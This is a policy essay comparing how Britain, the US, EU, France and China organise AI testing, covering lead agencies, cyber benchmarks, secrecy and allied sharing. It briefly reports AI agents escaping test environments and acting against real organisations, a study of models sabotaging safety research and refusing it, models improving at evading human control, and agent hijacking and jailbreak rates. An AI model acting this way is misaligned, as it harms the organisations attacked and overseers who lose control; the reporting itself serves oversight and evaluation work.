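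The Cabinet Office's role kept growing through the autumn. Jade Leung left her full-time posts as the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of September, but stayed on as the institute's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), published in October, promised up to £300 million in government money and company commitments. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reported that on 30 November Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

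By then Burnham was talking mainly about safety. He told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems, basing the warning on a letter he had asked AISI to publish. The letter said that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable models, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute therefore had its greatest influence when it warned about a danger that can arise without an adversary, although ministers had chosen its name with criminals and weapons in mind.

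### Partners in defence, policing and intelligence

The framing may have had more effect on the institute's partners than on its home. In the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), the statement that explained the new name to both Houses, ministers listed the bodies that AISI would work with:

- The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory is the Ministry of Defence's research arm and has experts on chemical and biological weapons.
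- The Home Office shares the new criminal misuse team with the institute.
- The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the government's technical authority on cyber security. It belongs to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency and the NSA's closest counterpart.
- The Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government launched in 2024, studies threats to and from AI, including those from hostile states.

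The statement also mentioned "the national security community", which in Britain usually includes the intelligence agencies. It described all of these bodies as partners and gave none of them authority over the institute. Their position is much weaker than the NSA director's under Trump's order.

People have also moved between GCHQ and the institute. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became AISI's interim director, as Transformer first reported. Someone with that background would find it easy to reach people at GCHQ. But the appointment was temporary, and by November 2026 the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

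Security bodies gained a larger role after AI agents began breaking into other organisations' systems. On 12 October 2026 Narayan announced that the NCSC, AISI and the culture and digital department would work out how to contain such incidents. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, would lead a cross-government programme to strengthen cyber defences. Ministers also planned to amend a cyber security bill to cover "loss-of-control" risks, including the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

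The Budget later that month provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit that will investigate "rogue agentic incidents", and £70 million for a centre at the NCSC that will look for weaknesses in the country's computer systems (Professional Security, *Budget comments*, 2026). Most definitions would class a rogue agent as a safety problem, but ministers assigned it to a unit with "security" in its name and wrote it into a law about hacking.

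This is the best British evidence that a security framing draws work towards security bodies, but there is a simpler explanation. An agent that has escaped its test environment behaves like an intruder, and the NCSC already deals with intruders at short notice, while AISI's researchers do not run an emergency service. Ministers would probably have called the NCSC even if they had never used the word "security".

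### Two institutes with similar work and different fortunes

Britain's institute and the American center, CAISI, do similar work under a security framing, although only the British institute has "security" in its name. The two have fared differently, which suggests that the framing does not determine a body's standing.

The British institute has far more money than CAISI. In mid-2026 Transformer put its funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times the size. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story from late November, repeated the news agency's earlier funding ratio of eight to one. Transformer counted about $15 million for CAISI, with $10 million from Congress and $5 million as one year's half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Six times $15 million is $90 million, and eight times the $10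 million from Congress is $80 million, so the two ratios are roughly consistent and imply a British budget of somewhere between $80 million and $90 million a year.

That was before October's Budget gave AISI another £120 million. The gap will widen even if the Treasury spreads the money over several years.

Influence is harder to measure. Transformer compared the safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable. In them, the companies credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This suggests that AISI has more influence, but developers choose whom to credit, and a tester who works in classified settings may find flaws that can't be published. Other governments' use of AISI's tools is better evidence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes run their tests on Inspect, AISI's free evaluation software,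 and that evaluators in the United States also use it.

Neither body can compel a company to do anything, and AISI would need new legislation to gain that power. In September 2026, the White House asked American developers to withhold their newest models from British testers. AISI had no legal power to demand access and waited 17 days to regain it.

Political support helps explain the difference, which cannot come from legal powers and which the security label does not explain. Three British prime ministers from two parties have backed AISI, and for a time its chief technology officer was also the prime minister's adviser. The White House, by contrast, removed CAISI's director after four days. CAISI also has rivals for its work, since Trump's order gives the NSA and the Treasury formal roles in testing, while the NCSC and the defence laboratory mostly add expertise that AISI lacks.

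Commercial interests may also matter. The largest American developers can lobby their own government over a test result that might delay a product. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes Britain as having no major developer, although Google DeepMind, which has an American parent company, is based in London. British ministers therefore have less to lose from an unwelcome finding. They also have little to offer the companies besides good testing.

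Both bodies moved closer to the head of government in 2026. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office in July, and in October CNA carried a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. The results so far have been nearly opposite, since Burnham asked AISI to publish its warning and quoted it to Parliament, whereas White House officials had reportedly told CAISSI to stop publishing its assessments. What a leader wants from the testers seems to matter more than their place in government.

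### The European Union regulates a product

The EU treats AI mainly as a product. Its AI Act of 2024 rests chiefly on the treaty article that lets the Union harmonise rules for its single market, which is also the legal basis for its rules on toys and lifts. A company that wants to sell a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, must show through a "conformity assessment" that the system meets the Act's requirements. For some products, an independent certifier called a notified body carries out the assessment.

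Guo and Zhang found these procedures at the centre of the EU's texts. Besides measuring which terms appear near "safety", they scored each term by its *eigenvector centrality*, which is high when a term has links to other well-connected terms. In its standard form the score is

cᵢ = (1/λ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ cⱼ

where cᵢ is the score of term i, wᵢⱼ is the strength of its link to term j, and λ is a constant that makes the scores consistent with one another. The highest score in the EU texts went to "conformity assessment" (0.455), just ahead of "notified body" and "quality management" (both 0.451). In the Chinese texts the leaders were "generated content" (0.484) and "labelling" (0.460).

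Guo and Zhang take these terms to be the points through which each government exercises power. This reading is reasonable for job-screening software but misleading for frontier models. No notified body certifies a model like Mythos before its release in Europe. A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, and the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission's digital directorate, supervises them.

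The AI Office has the powers that AISI and CAISI lack. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Office can demand documents and evaluate the model itself, and the Commission can order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these developers could be fined starting in August 2026.

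The Office looks for much the same risks as officials in London and Washington. The Commission's code of practice for these developers, which experts completed in July 2025, names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Kyle's list for the British institute also began with weapons and hacking. The risks alone therefore cannot explain why the lead body is a market regulator in Brussels and a security institute in London.

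### Where the AI Act stops

The Commission had little choice about its framing. Under the EU treaties, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State", so even a Commission that saw AI chiefly as a threat from hostile states would have had to regulate it largely as a product, because its legal authority lies in product regulation. Its powers shaped its framing, which is the reverse of the usual claim.

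The AI Act accordingly leaves out systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The important word is "exclusively", since many models have civilian and military users. Three versions of the same software show how it works:

- A company sells a model to the public, and an air force uses it as well. The company must meet all its obligations under the Act, but the air force's own use falls outside.
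- The company builds a targeting tool for the air force and nobody else. The Act does not apply.
- The air force later lends that tool to the police, who use it to search for suspects. The Act counts policing as a civilian purpose, so the tool comes back within the rules, and whoever uses it this way must make sure it complies.

The exclusion depends on the purpose of the work rather than who does it, so it can cover a private contractor as well as an army. It is hardest to apply to agencies that do both intelligence and police work. France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, also has the powers of a criminal police force. An analyst there could use the same program on a spying case, which falls outside the Act, and on a criminal investigation, which falls within it. Outsiders would struggle to check whether the Act applied to a particular use.

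Civil-liberties groups objected during the negotiations that governments could escape the rules by calling something national security. The EU's highest court gave them some support in a 2020 case about phone and internet records, when it held that a government cannot avoid EU law simply by invoking national security. But that case concerned duties governments had imposed on private telecoms companies, and the AI Act's exclusion has broader wording. How far the court would apply its reasoning to AI remains open.

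The split also affects what the AI Office can know. The Office can require a developer to hand over test results on biological weapons, while AISI can only request them. But the people who can judge whether those results are alarming often work for national intelligence services and defence laboratories, and the treaties let member states withhold information if they think disclosing it would harm their essential security interests. The Office could therefore have a legal right to a result but nobody on hand with the clearance to interpret it.

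### France gives its security secretariat a share

France set up its testing institute on 31 January 2025, ten days before the Paris summit, and put two bodies in charge of it. The president wanted an optimistic conversation about AI at the summit, and if such public language predicted the lead body, the economy ministry would have run the institute alone.

The institute is INESIA, from the French for National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of Artificial Intelligence. Two bodies steer it. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) works for the prime minister and prepares the meetings at which the president and ministers decide on defence. The Directorate General for Enterprise is the part of the economy ministry that promotes French industry. The French institute had "Security" in its name two weeks before Kyle announced the British change, so France was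 not copying Britain.

INESIA is closer to a federation than to an agency. The government created no new legal entity for it. It brings together four existing organisations:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, which is part of the SGDSN;
- Inria, the public research institute for computer science;
- LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and product testing;
- PEReN, a team of data scientists who help regulators examine digital platforms.

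The secretariat therefore takes part in INESIA both directly, as one of the bodies that steer it, and through ANSSI. This gives it a larger role than British security agencies have at AISI, where they are partners without a formal share in the leadership. The government asked INESIA to analyse systemic risks in the field of national security, but also to support AI regulation and assess the performance and reliability of models. INESIA's metrology laboratory is better suited to checking whether products work as their makers claim than to counter-espionage.

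The secretariat's role probably owes more to habit than to any new view of AI. Britain put its cyber defenders inside an intelligence agency, while France kept ANSSI separate from its intelligence services and placed it under the prime minister's security secretariat long before anyone proposed an AI institute. When the French government later wanted people who could attack and defend a model, many of them already worked there.

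INESIA has no power to block a model. The AI Office in Brussels oversees general-purpose models from French developers such as Mistral, while the French government keeps control of its own military and intelligence uses of AI. France can therefore have a national security body help run its tests while being subject to a safety law that excludes national security.

### China joins state security to content control

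*Anquan* covers both safety and security, so the word alone does not determine which Chinese agency takes charge. Several do, and the most important for AI services is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), a state regulator that issues rules to companies. Under another name, the same organisation is the office of the Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Its officials can therefore act for the state and the party at once when they tell a chatbot company to change its product.

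Other bodies handle particular parts of *anquan*:

| Body | Main part in AI *anquan* |
|---|---|
| Central National Security Commission (party) | Sets overall policy on national security. In May 2023 its members called for better governance of AI and data security |
| CAC (party and state) | Public AI services, their content and the registers of algorithms |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy, telecoms and many technical standards |
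| Ministry of Public Security | Police work, including hacking and fraud |
| Ministry of State Security | Espionage, including theft of technology and data |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research programmes and research ethics |

China's main chatbot rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, combine these concerns. The CAC and six other state bodies issued them in July 2023. One article requires companies to keep their models from producing calls to overthrow the socialist system, ethnic hatred, pornography, false information and material that endangers national security. It also requires them to prevent discrimination when they choose data and design algorithms. In China one regulator can question a company about all of these requirements, which an English-speaking official would probably divide among an intelligence agency, a media regulator and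 an equality body.

A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the CAC. Officials can inspect the service and ask where the training data came from. If the company refuses to correct a problem, they can order it to suspend the service. The CAC therefore has more direct control than AISI or CAISI over what the public can use, and it uses that control partly for political censorship.

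Guo and Zhang's figures are consistent with this arrangement. After "stability", the terms closest to *anquan* in their Chinese texts include "evaluation", "rights and interests" and "filing". Filing is the administrative step through which the regulator learns that a model exists.

The Measures do not cover organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. They would therefore not cover an unreleased model that escaped from a laboratory, as an OpenAI model did in July 2026, although the police could still act under hacking laws. The standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance included loss of control in its AI safety framework of 2024. But the strictest rules grew out of internet censorship, which the CAC was handling years before ChatGPT, and they are much better suited to stopping chatbots from producing forbidden content than to preventing dangerous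 actions by AI agents.

### Framing and lead body compared

In these governments, the lead usually went to a body that already had a relevant legal power, the right staff or the leader's attention. The table shows which bodies led in late 2026, with the United States for comparison.

| Government | Stated framing | Lead body | Legal powers over frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Innovation and dominance, with many security tasks | White House officials; the NSA director decides which models are covered | No licence needed for release, but Commerce can impose export controls |
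| Britain | Security in the institute's name; human control in the prime minister's speeches | Cabinet Office, which houses AISI | AISI has none and relies on voluntary access |
| European Union | Health, safety and fundamental rights in a single market | AI Office, within the European Commission | Can demand information and test models; the Commission can fine developers and restrict models. Exclusively military and national security uses are exempt |
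| France | Opportunity at the Paris summit; "evaluation and security" in INESIA's name | SGDSN and the Directorate General for Enterprise jointly steer INESIA | INESIA has none; the EU's AI Act applies |
| China | *Anquan*, which includes political stability and accidents | CAC, as both party office and state regulator | Can require assessments and filings for public services and order their suspension |

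## What governments test and who sees the results

An intelligence agency and a standards agency could run the same hacking test on the same AI model and get the same score. Their framing could still affect the evaluation at four points:

- Officials choose which risks to test. If they worry mainly about hostile states, they will probably begin with weapons and hacking. If they worry about any harm to the public, they may add biased decisions.
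- They set a threshold, the level of ability that should cause alarm. A model that helps a teenager hack a school may offer nothing to a foreign spy agency, so the threshold depends on whom officials have in mind.
- They decide what access they need. An ordinary account is enough to test a finished product, but finding out what a thief could do with the model means removing its safeguards.
- They choose an audience. The public can't act on a safety warning that nobody publishes, while a security agency may fear that publishing will show attackers where to look.

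### The same test in two agencies

In a civilian example from July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published the results a week after the model's release, shortly before Moonshot planned to let anyone download it.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two exercises. One of them, ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a flawed copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and tries to build an attack. It earns credit in stages, from crashing the program to running code of its own, which would let an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% and never reached the last stage, which the best models reached on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

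The other exercise, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if somebody gave it access and told it to attack. They also said a real attack would be harder because nobody was defending the simulated network, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a way through.

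AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with other models but set no pass mark, leaving readers to judge how concerning the results are. Because ExploitBench is public, another laboratory can repeat that part of the work and dispute the result.

The NSA has not published a comparable assessment, so any description of how it would test a model is partly guesswork. If its staff tested a similar but unreleased American model under Executive Order 14409, they might replace the simulated company with a copy of a real electricity firm's network, weaknesses included, or use software flaws that nobody has fixed yet. They would then have to decide whether the model's score puts it over a secret threshold. The developer might learn the answer, but the order does not require anyone to tell the public that the model crossed the threshold, or even that the test took place.

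| | Kimi K3, tested by AISI and CAISI | An American model, tested by the NSA |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Hacking | Hacking |
| Threshold | None; testers compared it with other models | A classified line |
| Access | A model already on the market | An unreleased model, if the developer agrees |
| Audience | Everyone | Officials, plus developers and researchers "as appropriate" |

Both agencies test for hacking, so the subject of a test doesn't reliably show whether it is framed as safety or security. The agencies differ most in what people outside the government can learn about their tests.

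### The classified procedure

Under the White House order, the NSA's director uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, who get it early to strengthen their defences.

The access period lasts at most 30 days and ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before it goes on sale. For example, a company could give officials access on 30 January, give the model to banks and power companies on 1 March, and not sell it to the public until the summer. A month is probably enough for automated tests like ExploitBench, but it would leave little time for an experiment that needs human volunteers.

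The government has to protect what it receives. The order mentions confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and "insider-risk" (the danger that an official might leak or steal the model). A developer has reason to care about these terms before it agrees, because every extra copy of an advanced model gives thieves another target.

### What outsiders cannot check

The Federation of American Scientists' October critique of the order, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. The order also contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a company the government leaves out can't tell whether it was unqualified or out of favour.

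Small choices in testing can change a model's score, which makes mistakes easy. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, scored 5 to 10% lower on CAISI's mathematics tests without a prompt that its developer had recommended. It also scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment but 24% in CAISI's joint assessment with AISI. The joint assessment does not explain the difference. If the threshold for a covered model were 23%, whether GLM-5.2 met it would depend on which result officials used.

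Readers can see that discrepancy because both figures are public. When a benchmark is secret, they can't check whether its tasks resemble real attacks, whether the settings suited the model or whether two companies were treated the same way. Equal treatment matters to a company such as Anthropic, whose dispute with the administration may have caused CAISI to lose a director.

There are good reasons for some secrecy, though. A benchmark made of unpatched software flaws would give attackers a list of targets, and model answers to questions about nerve agents could serve as instructions. Publishing ExploitBench is less risky because its flaws already have patches.

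Developers could also train their models on published questions, deliberately or by accident, since the questions end up on the internet. The models then "overfit", meaning that their scores on the test overstate their abilities. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds tests with CAISI, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests for this reason (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

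CAISI's (2026) evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro gives some idea of how much hidden questions can affect scores. The table compares scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, with scores on PortBench, a test that CAISI built and kept private.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified | PortBench | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (US) | 81% | 78% | 3 |
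| Opus 4.6 (US) | 79% | 60% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | 74% | 44% | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (US) | 73% | 41% | 32 |

DeepSeek's model scores close to the American leaders on the public test and far behind them on PortBench, the private one. Training on public questions could explain the gap, but OpenAI's small model, GPT-5.4 mini, dropped just as far. PortBench also tests a different skill, rewriting a program in another language, and may be harder. The figures are better evidence that a private test can separate strong models from weaker ones than that DeepSeek trained its model on public questions.

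Officials can keep test questions secret and still publish the method and scores, as CAISI does in its reports on its private tests. One of these tests consists of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, which CAISI submits both on their own and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The NSA could similarly publish the types of task, the margin of error and the number of models it has designated. The threshold is harder to release, because a developer that knew it could tune a model to score just below it.

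The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. They would probably catch technical errors. However, the ones the federation suggests already work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA, whose work they would be checking, than of the developers.

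### How CAISI runs its tests

CAISI also works partly in secret. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, counted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Only a few of these led to public reports, and some testing takes place in classified settings with the interagency TRAINS Taskforce.

The Biden administration set up the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) taskforce in November 2024, with the NSA among its first members. So the American institute was already treating AI partly as a security matter, with an intelligence agency's help, when it still had "safety" in its name.

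Developers often give CAISI models with reduced safeguards, and the meaning of a score depends on which ones were removed. System-level safeguards are filters around a model that block dangerous requests and answers, while model-level safeguards are refusals the model learned in training. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI measured ability using versions of the American models that had no filters but kept their trained refusals. The scores may therefore understate what someone could do after removing both. CAISI tested the safeguards using the public versions, with the filters on.

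### What CAISI found in Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. The table lists five assessments that followed. Most of these models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

| Published | Model | What the testers examined | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | Ability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, political content, popularity | Behind the best American model on almost every test |
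| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Ability, censorship, popularity | Best Chinese model so far, but only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ability, cost | About eight months behind the American frontier |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Ability, hijacking, safeguards | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with AISI) | Hacking | Ahead of GLM-5.2, well behind the best American models |

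The figure of eight months comes from a method that psychologists developed for exams. CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as a question, then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the pattern of right and wrong answers. On its scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. If a model has rating *r* and a task has difficulty *d*, the chance of success is

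p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of completing a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of completing. CAISI then looked for an earlier leading American model with a rating similar to DeepSeek's and found GPT-5, which had come out about eight months before.

That gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, its model matched American models released two months earlier. CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, so it could not have picked those on which DeepSeek did badly. But a different reasonable set could still give a different gap.

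The most damaging results came in September 2025, when NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the study an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

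Later results were more favourable to the Chinese developers, which suggests that CAISI's staff were not simply writing to suit Lutnick. In 2025 they found an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 they found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American rival on five of seven benchmarks. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks they tried worked on GLM-5.2, which also refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused to build an exploit when the task didn't sound malicious, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did.

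CAISI compared the safeguards of GLM-5.2 and American models under different conditions. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters that the developer, Z.ai, might use in its own service, while the American models had their developers' filters. CAISI acknowledged that testing through Z.ai's service might have produced different results. This would be an unfair way to compare the services for consumers, but it is a sensible way to test for misuse, because criminals can download the model too.

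The framing influenced which risks the early assessments covered. The government had asked CAISI to look for foreign influence, so it measured how often models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's positions. In December 2025 CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English. It also counted downloads, which are a better measure of competition with China than of danger. None of the main results for the three 2026 models concerns political content. For Kimi K3 at least, the scope was narrower because the way the testers had to host the model limited which tests they could run.

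### The halt to public reports

White House officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its model assessments, but it continued testing and working with other agencies, according to the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. Analysts expected the public to learn less if security agencies gained more control.

But the assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both came out after that instruction. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July on its cover but quotes Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so CAISI was still working on it well into the month. Officials have not explained why the assessments were published. The White House may have made an exception for Chinese models, which the Action Plan had told CAISI to write about, or it may have objected only to reports on American ones.

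The two reports also included some public information about American models, because CAISI used them for comparison. The appendix to the report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese competitor, has a public measurement of how well Anthropic's Mythos Preview could hack. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%.

It is unclear whether the halt has ended. Members of Congress asked about it in August, and that autumn an Associated Press story still said that the center, by then called CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research. That was slightly too broad, because the center was still publishing advice on how to test models, though its own test results had become scarce. On 24 November it released draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the help a model gives someone beyond what they could already do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments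 on the draft until 22 February.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary testing framework the order called for, but it does not appear to have published it. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that officials had not disclosed the document, the measures it uses or its starting date. They also would not say who had seen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News (2026) asked about it.

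Keeping the framework secret is harder to justify than keeping the benchmark secret. Publishing how a company applies for a review, how long officials have to reply and how the company can contest a decision would help companies outside the process a good deal and hackers only a little. If the framework also contains test thresholds, officials could remove those and publish the rest.

### The work that stayed public

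Britain's AISI has kept publishing under its security name. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers tests of more than 30 models. According to MLex's summary of the main findings, models had improved quickly at hacking and now far surpassed PhD-level experts in parts of chemistry and biology. The testers could still break every model's safeguards, though it took much longer than before. They also found that models were getting better at the skills they would need to evade human control. Daws (2026) reported in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* that AISI published technical guidance in October 2026 on gaps in how developers test models during training.

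A combined report on 30 models embarrasses any one company less than a report on a single model would, and it gives attackers less useful information. It is also less helpful to a hospital deciding whether to buy a particular product. AISI has sometimes reported on individual models, including Kimi K3 and, in 2024, OpenAI's o1, which it tested jointly with its American counterpart before release.

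The international network of testing institutes publishes work on testing methods. MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026) reported that the network's members agreed in February 2026 on principles for a test's objectives, making results reproducible and being open about how testers got them. They had not settled how to test whole AI systems, rather than just the models inside them, or what information to share. They met again in Seoul, and on 23 July AISI published a further document on best practice and open questions.

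Institutes can agree on such principles even when they disagree about which risks matter most. Testers worried about discrimination and testers worried about nerve agents both need to know whether repeating a test would give the same result. Agreeing on what to share is harder, because the members' governments have different views of who counts as an adversary.

NIST opened a new evaluation platform, AI Technology Evaluation, in the same month. It belongs to a different part of the agency from CAISI. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as a source of exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. NIST calls it a "sequestered testbed" because it keeps the test data away from the people whose models it grades. Researchers can take part in the test but can't train a model on the questions, which protects the test from overfitting without making the whole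 process classified.

CAISSI's partnership with Scale AI took a similar approach to a security risk. Their DualChem benchmark has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. The government chose the subject, and Scale kept the data from developers. In October 2026, Scale announced the overall results for about 30 models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly. FedScoop reported that the models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous, and that they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. Developers can use that finding to improve their safeguards, but it would be hard for a poisoner to exploit.

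### What dropped out and what survived

The clearest loss is testing for bias, which the British institute planned in 2023 and ministers ruled out as a focus when they changed its name in 2025. In the United States, the Action Plan that directed CAISI to study Chinese models also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. CAISI did go on to measure one kind of bias, whether models favoured the Chinese Communist Party. It could use much the same method to measure whether they favour one ethnic group when they assess job applicants.

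Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, and that this overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The tests are evidence that those risks get less attention. They are weaker evidence that the security framing is the reason, at least in America, where officials removed diversity from NIST's guidance for political reasons that had little to do with national security.

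Britain's AISI continued its research on loss of control after it was renamed. A month after the renaming, it published its approach to "misuse and loss of control", and a research agenda followed in May 2025. At the end of that year, AISI described a partnership with Google DeepMind on alignment, which includes monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble and studying how emotional relationships with AI affect people. The work on emotional relationships involves no adversary and has no obvious link to crime, so ministers did not remove everything outside a narrow idea of security.

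AISI researchers also tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research by deliberately doing it badly when asked to help. Nexairi Mentis's summary of the April 2026 paper reports no confirmed sabotage, although two Anthropic models often refused to do the work. Such results are less informative if models recognise the test, because they may then behave better than usual, but the researchers found that the models could not reliably tell the test from real use.

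Published American work reveals less about uncontrolled behaviour. CAISI's hijacking tests measure whether an attacker can take over an agent, and its hacking tests measure what a model can do when someone directs it. Neither would show whether a model might break into a company on its own initiative, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The NSA's benchmark also measures hacking ability. CAISI may study uncontrolled behaviour in its unpublished evaluations, but outsiders cannot tell.

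Testers also lack a standard method. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that earlier tests of AI agents measured only the final result. If an agent had to book a flight, the tester checked whether the booking was correct, so the agent could make a serious mistake along the way and still pass.

During one of its own routine hacking evaluations, AISI found that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. It published an incident report describing its findings and response.

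## Which allies share models and test results

Governments that cooperate on AI testing can share their methods, their findings or the models themselves, but very few countries receive all three. If British testers found a prompt that made an unreleased American model explain how to grow a dangerous virus, they could safely tell any country how they ran the test. They would show the prompt only to officials they trusted to keep it secret, because it could help a terrorist. To share the model itself, they would need the consent of the company that built it.

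Three kinds of arrangement connect the testers, and each admits countries for a different reason.

| Arrangement | What admits a country | What members can share | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network of testing institutes | Scientific capacity: a public body that can help develop tests | Methods, tools and results fit to publish | Its published work leaves out secret material |
| Five Eyes | Trust between intelligence agencies | Sensitive findings, such as a new way to break into a system | Five countries, with no claim on companies' models |
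| Bilateral agreement | Two governments' decision to work together | Whatever the two agree on, including joint tests | The developer must still supply an unreleased model |

Britain's AISI signed a memorandum of understanding with its American counterpart early on, and the two began to test models together. They needed OpenAI's agreement to test o1 before its release, whereas the Chinese model Kimi K3 was already on the market when they tested it. Sharing an unreleased model normally means that its developer gives both governments access. A government can encourage the company to give an ally access, or try to stop it.

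### Ten members and their shared methods

The Network, which grew out of the Seoul summit, met in San Francisco in November 2024. Britain became its coordinator in December 2025, when its name changed. In July 2026, the UK government still listed the same ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

Before the San Francisco meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) advised the members to choose work that benefits from collaboration, such as setting common standards. The Network has mostly worked on something close to that. Its members compare testing methods and publish the ones they agree are sound.

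According to the AI Security Institute, one point of agreement is that testers should check models in different languages and cultural settings, because safeguards may not work equally well in all of them. A model that refuses to write a scam letter in English might write a convincing one in Korean or Swahili. Testers in Seoul or Nairobi are more likely to notice this than testers in London.

In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed *Best Practice* (2026), a guide to automated tests of language models. They also divided up some of the questions left open in February. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, and France's wrote about what to test first when time and computing power are short. The next guidance will focus on AI agents.

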